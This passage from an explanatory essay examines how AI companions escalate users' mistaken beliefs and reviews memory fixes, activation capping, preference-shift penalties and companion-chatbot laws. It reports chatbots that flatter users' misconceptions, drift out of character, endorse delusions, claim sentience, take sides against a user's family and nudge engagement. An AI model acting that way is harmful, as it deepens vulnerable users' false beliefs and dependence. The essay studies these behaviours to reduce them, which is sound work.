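Much of the harm came from extracting memories from the conversations. Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to about 47 tokens (a few dozen words) and kept mainly the user's side. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot in the earlier conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). Zep seems to keep some of the chatbot's side, and with Zep the chatbot's objections lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. The way the software presents memories to the model also matters.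 Full conversations placed in the prompt normally used for memories gave a rate of 21.4%, compared with 31.2% for extracted memories in the same prompt.

They then tried three fixes on Mem0, the most sycophantic of the systems, and checked that it could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Fix | Switched to the user's moral view | Recall questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
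| Warn the model that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract from the chatbot's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the memories with a prose summary | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two fixes didn't reduce recall, so a memory doesn't have to be sycophantic to be useful. Neither is ready for a product, though. The researchers made Mem0 read the chatbot's messages by relabelling them as the user's, and the system then often recorded a misconception and its correction as one muddled opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a history grew. All of these tests followed a single short conversation, so they don't show how long a stored opinion would keep influencing a companion.

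Both better fixes also depend on the chatbot having objected in the first place. If Wren has spent three months agreeing with Ruth, an accurate summary will preserve that agreement.

### Expiry, editing and resets

A companion could let some of its notes expire. "Ruth's sister is dismissive" might lapse after a month, while the sister's name and birthday stayed. This would fail if Ruth complained about her sister every evening, because each complaint would renew the note. No published trial appears to have compared companions with and without expiry. Memory did not make chatbots noticeably more appealing in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, so most users might not miss much, but some would. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes users who found that remembering for the companion had become a form of emotional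 labour, because it kept losing experiences that mattered to them.

Users can also correct what a companion has stored, but whether that works seems to depend on timing. When the user in the MIST conversations admitted the mistake before the conversation ended, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In tests by Mao and colleagues, requests to correct a claim that an agent had already saved usually failed. A larger problem is that the people who most need to edit a note are the least likely to think it wrong. Once Ruth is certain about her sister, the note looks accurate to her. It might help if Wren displayed, beside the note, what Ruth wrote on 3 March, including her remark that she might just be tired.

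A full reset is the least selective measure, and a single one only delays the escalation. Suppose the pair with a gain of 2 is escalating without any outside push when the company wipes Wren's memory. Ruth's suspicion falls by about 40% over the next 11 sessions, then climbs, returning to its pre-wipe level after 35. Regular resets work better. A wipe every 30 sessions would reduce her suspicion by about an eighth each time, and a wipe every 20 sessions by a third.

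Damping the loop can distress the user, sometimes severely. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. In another case, a model update changed the personality by which the user recognised the companion. These are individual accounts, and an outage doesn't upset everyone, but the people most attached to a companion are also the most likely to need damping. A company could try to fade only the companion's opinions and leave its name, voice and private jokes unchanged. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would find that easier.

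### Holding the companion near its default character

Wren's response to Ruth depends partly on how easily the underlying model leaves its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this persona drift inside three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard, while the researchers recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They averaged the lists for the default assistant, subtracted the average for the roles, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activity lies along this direction, the more assistant-like the model is in that reply.

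The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The messages that led to the least assistant-like replies disclosed emotional vulnerability, pushed the model to reflect on itself, demanded to know what its experience felt like, or asked for a particular literary voice, and most of these are ordinary in conversations with a companion.

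The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In the two-number model, this looks like a high e and a low d within a conversation. In the chat logs of people who were harmed, however, a chatbot's earlier endorsements of delusions strongly predicted later ones, which suggests the opposite. Both findings could be right if those users kept returning to subjects that pull a model out of character.

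To limit the drift, the researchers corrected the model's activity as it wrote:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length one), and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along that axis. The correction acts only when this position is below a floor τ, raising it to τ and leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. The team set the floor near the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

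This "activation capping" cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to do harm. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The team chose the settings that did best on these same prompts and tests, so the result is probably somewhat inflated. The uncapped models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so many harmful replies remain even after a cut of nearly 60%.

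A few replayed conversations provide evidence closer to companion use. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" without capping, but responded more cautiously with it. In another, a user withdrew from everyone else. Qwen promised to be there forever without capping, but gently encouraged the user to seek out other people with it. Each user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replays can't show whether a real user would have calmed down.

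Unlike lowering e, a cap leaves small departures alone and stops large ones. This could matter a lot for a pair with two stable states. In the earlier example, where Wren's support could not exceed 20, lowering that cap to 15 would bring the suspicious state down to 15. A cap below 10 would eliminate that state, so Ruth's suspicion would always fade once the push ended.

Companion companies might resist the idea, since they sell characters that are not assistants. Capped Qwen would still play a role, but nobody has tested whether people would enjoy a companion held this close to its default. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which an app that rents its model from another company usually lacks. Even a chatbot that keeps an ordinary assistant's voice can agree with everything Ruth writes.

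### Penalising changes in the user

Developers can also try to train escalation away. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data backfired in some of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because the model learned subtler forms of harm. Researchers who study recommender systems have instead proposed a training goal that penalizes the system for changing the user.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored a recommender on how well each item suited the user's current tastes, her original tastes, and the "natural" tastes she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. A system that changes her tastes to make them easier to satisfy scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

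In simulations, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, −0.08 when judged by the users' original tastes and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by 30%, which a company would notice, though the team describes the loss as slight. The penalised system's engagement was only 8% below that of an unpenalised recommender that looked one step ahead, so much of the lost engagement had come from the first system changing its users. The researchers chose the equations for the simulated users so that manipulation would increase engagement, and real users may not behave that way.

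"Natural" is hard to define in a conversation. A recommender can serve random videos, but random replies from a companion would be nonsense. Ruth's opinion on the first day is easier to define but is a worse standard. A companion trained to preserve it would be penalised if she learned something true about her sister and rewarded for talking her out of it. Carroll and colleagues recognise this problem and don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

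A more workable baseline might be the opinion Ruth would have reached with a copy of Wren that never adapted to her. Developers could estimate it from randomised pauses like those in the previous section. This would penalise only the effect of personalisation, not the effect of having a companion at all. Developers would also need a way to measure beliefs from conversation and a model of how each reply changes them. Carroll and colleagues could infer tastes from choices among listed items, but people in a conversation don't choose from a list.

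Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, explain why such a model of the user is necessary. Their recommender never suggests anything harmful, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find harmful material elsewhere. It tries to maximise

P(click) − λ · P(harm), where P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) · q

Here λ is the weight on avoiding harm, and q is the chance that something she finds by herself is harmful. If her tastes are fixed, q is fixed too, and the only way to reduce harm is to get more clicks. The penalty therefore doesn't change the best policy, however large λ is.

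Once tastes drift towards whatever people consume, q depends on the recommendations and the penalty starts to matter. Chee and colleagues tested this with film ratings, counting films with severe parental warnings as harmful. For science fiction, a recommender that allowed for drift lowered the chance of a harmful choice from 5.4% to 3.7% and raised clicks from 75% to 81%, compared with one that assumed fixed tastes. The drift came from the researchers' own equations, so these figures show what the method can do if people change as it assumes.

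A companion that treated Ruth as fixed would make the same mistake in a more personal form. If she might otherwise spend the evening on a paranoid web forum, keeping her talking to Wren for as long as possible would seem the safest policy. To do better, Wren's developers would have to predict what months of evenings with Wren would do to her. They would also have to define harm for a conversation in which no single reply is harmful.

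### Reality checks and other people

Wren's influence on Ruth should fall if she knows where its opinions come from. Wren might remind her that it knows about her sister only from what Ruth has told it, then ask what else could explain the silence. The reminder would show Ruth that Wren's agreement reflects her own account. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warnings made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. No one seems to have tested such reminders with people who use companions.

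A check against the outside world is stronger, because it uses evidence that did not come through the companion. It can still fail if the companion explains the result away, as ChatGPT did after Micky Small's trip to the beach. Ruth could guard against this by writing down beforehand what would change her mind, such as her sister suggesting a visit.

Disagreement from Wren itself may cost the company users, and Ruth might simply move to a more agreeable companion.

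Other people can speed up Ruth's own recovery, as her friends did in the model. A companion can encourage those friendships or quietly compete with them. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed wanted to go to a concert that her parents didn't support, and her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. That may have been true and kind, but the companion was taking her side against her parents. Several research teams have counted how often chatbots recommend outside help, but none measured whether users then called a friend or whether doing so helped them.

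### Reminders, time limits and the law

California and New York have written a few of these measures into law. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with New York's *Section 1701* (2025) and *Section 1702* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | To known minors, and to others if a reasonable person would be misled | To every user at the start, at most once a day |
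| Repeated notice | Every three hours, to known minors, with a reminder to take a break | Every three hours, to every user |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol and referral to crisis services | A protocol for detection and referral to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general |

Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people start to treat a chatbot as human, and that the notice is meant to interrupt their growing attachment. This is plausible, but neither state's law is based on a trial of it, and no such trial appears to exist. Many of the people in trouble also don't believe the chatbot is human, which is the belief the notice corrects. In nearly all the chat logs from people who were harmed, the chatbot had claimed or implied that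 it was sentient. A user who believes she has awakened a conscious machine can accept that it is not human without giving up that belief.

Session length may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may be better signs of dependence. The model of Ruth and Wren also suggests that frequency matters, since a second daily chat was enough to cause a runaway. Someone who talks for an hour six times a day would never see a three-hour reminder. A company that wanted people to chat less often could start by reducing the unprompted messages its companions send. A participant in the study by Chen and Hiniker suspected that these messages were partly the platform's way of nudging users to chat.

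California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. Character.AI has chosen a stricter rule and is barring minors from its chatbots (Bay City News, 2026, *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots*).

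A time limit could weaken the loop by reducing Wren's influence and leaving Ruth more time for sleep and friends. No trial has yet shown that it does, and the trial by Fang and colleagues found only a correlation between heavy use and worse outcomes. A limit on one app also doesn't stop users from switching to another, and a sudden cut-off could distress the most attached users, as an outage does.

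An early version of California's SB 243 targeted escalation more directly. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. The enacted law contains neither provision. From July 2027 it will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issue each year, but not how much people use their companions or whether that use is growing. The public data will therefore help little in judging whether any of these measures work.

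### Who should decide?

All of these measures can deprive users of something they want. Adults are generally free to spend their evenings as they like, and many have no better listener.

Damping also affects true and false beliefs alike, because a lower gain weakens the response to a real grievance as much as to an imaginary one. If Ruth's sister really is cruel, Ruth is learning something true as she grows more certain, and a damped companion would delay that. A woman gathering the courage to leave a violent partner might benefit from a companion whose support grows with her resolve.

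A limit for everyone would also burden most users, who would have stopped escalating anyway. Applying it only to users at risk would require detecting them, which would bring false alarms and a loss of privacy.

The appeal to what users want is weaker when the companion helped create that desire. This may have happened in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some damping overrides nobody's choice. A company that leaves engagement out of its training rewards, or stops its companions from begging users to stay, removes pressure that users never asked for. But wiping a memory that someone wanted to keep, or locking an adult out after an hour, does override the user's choice.

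Letting people set their own limits in advance would avoid part of the conflict. On a calm day, Ruth could ask Wren to suggest an innocent explanation whenever she mentions her sister, and to keep doing so for a day after she tells it to stop. That would leave the decision with her, though someone already deep in a spiral is unlikely to set such limits.

Protecting minors is easier to justify, but it affects adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An adult may therefore have to prove her age to a company that already has her private conversations, or accept limits designed for a child.

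A chatbot can offer support without an open-ended bond. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to a single chatbot session or to surveys alone. The session helped participants reinterpret the breakup. A week later, distress had fallen significantly more in the chatbot group, and a smaller advantage seemed to last through the following month. A single session leaves no later conversation for a loop to build on. But the comparison group had no conversation at all, so another kind of conversation might have helped as much, and one session can't provide company for a person who wants it every evening.
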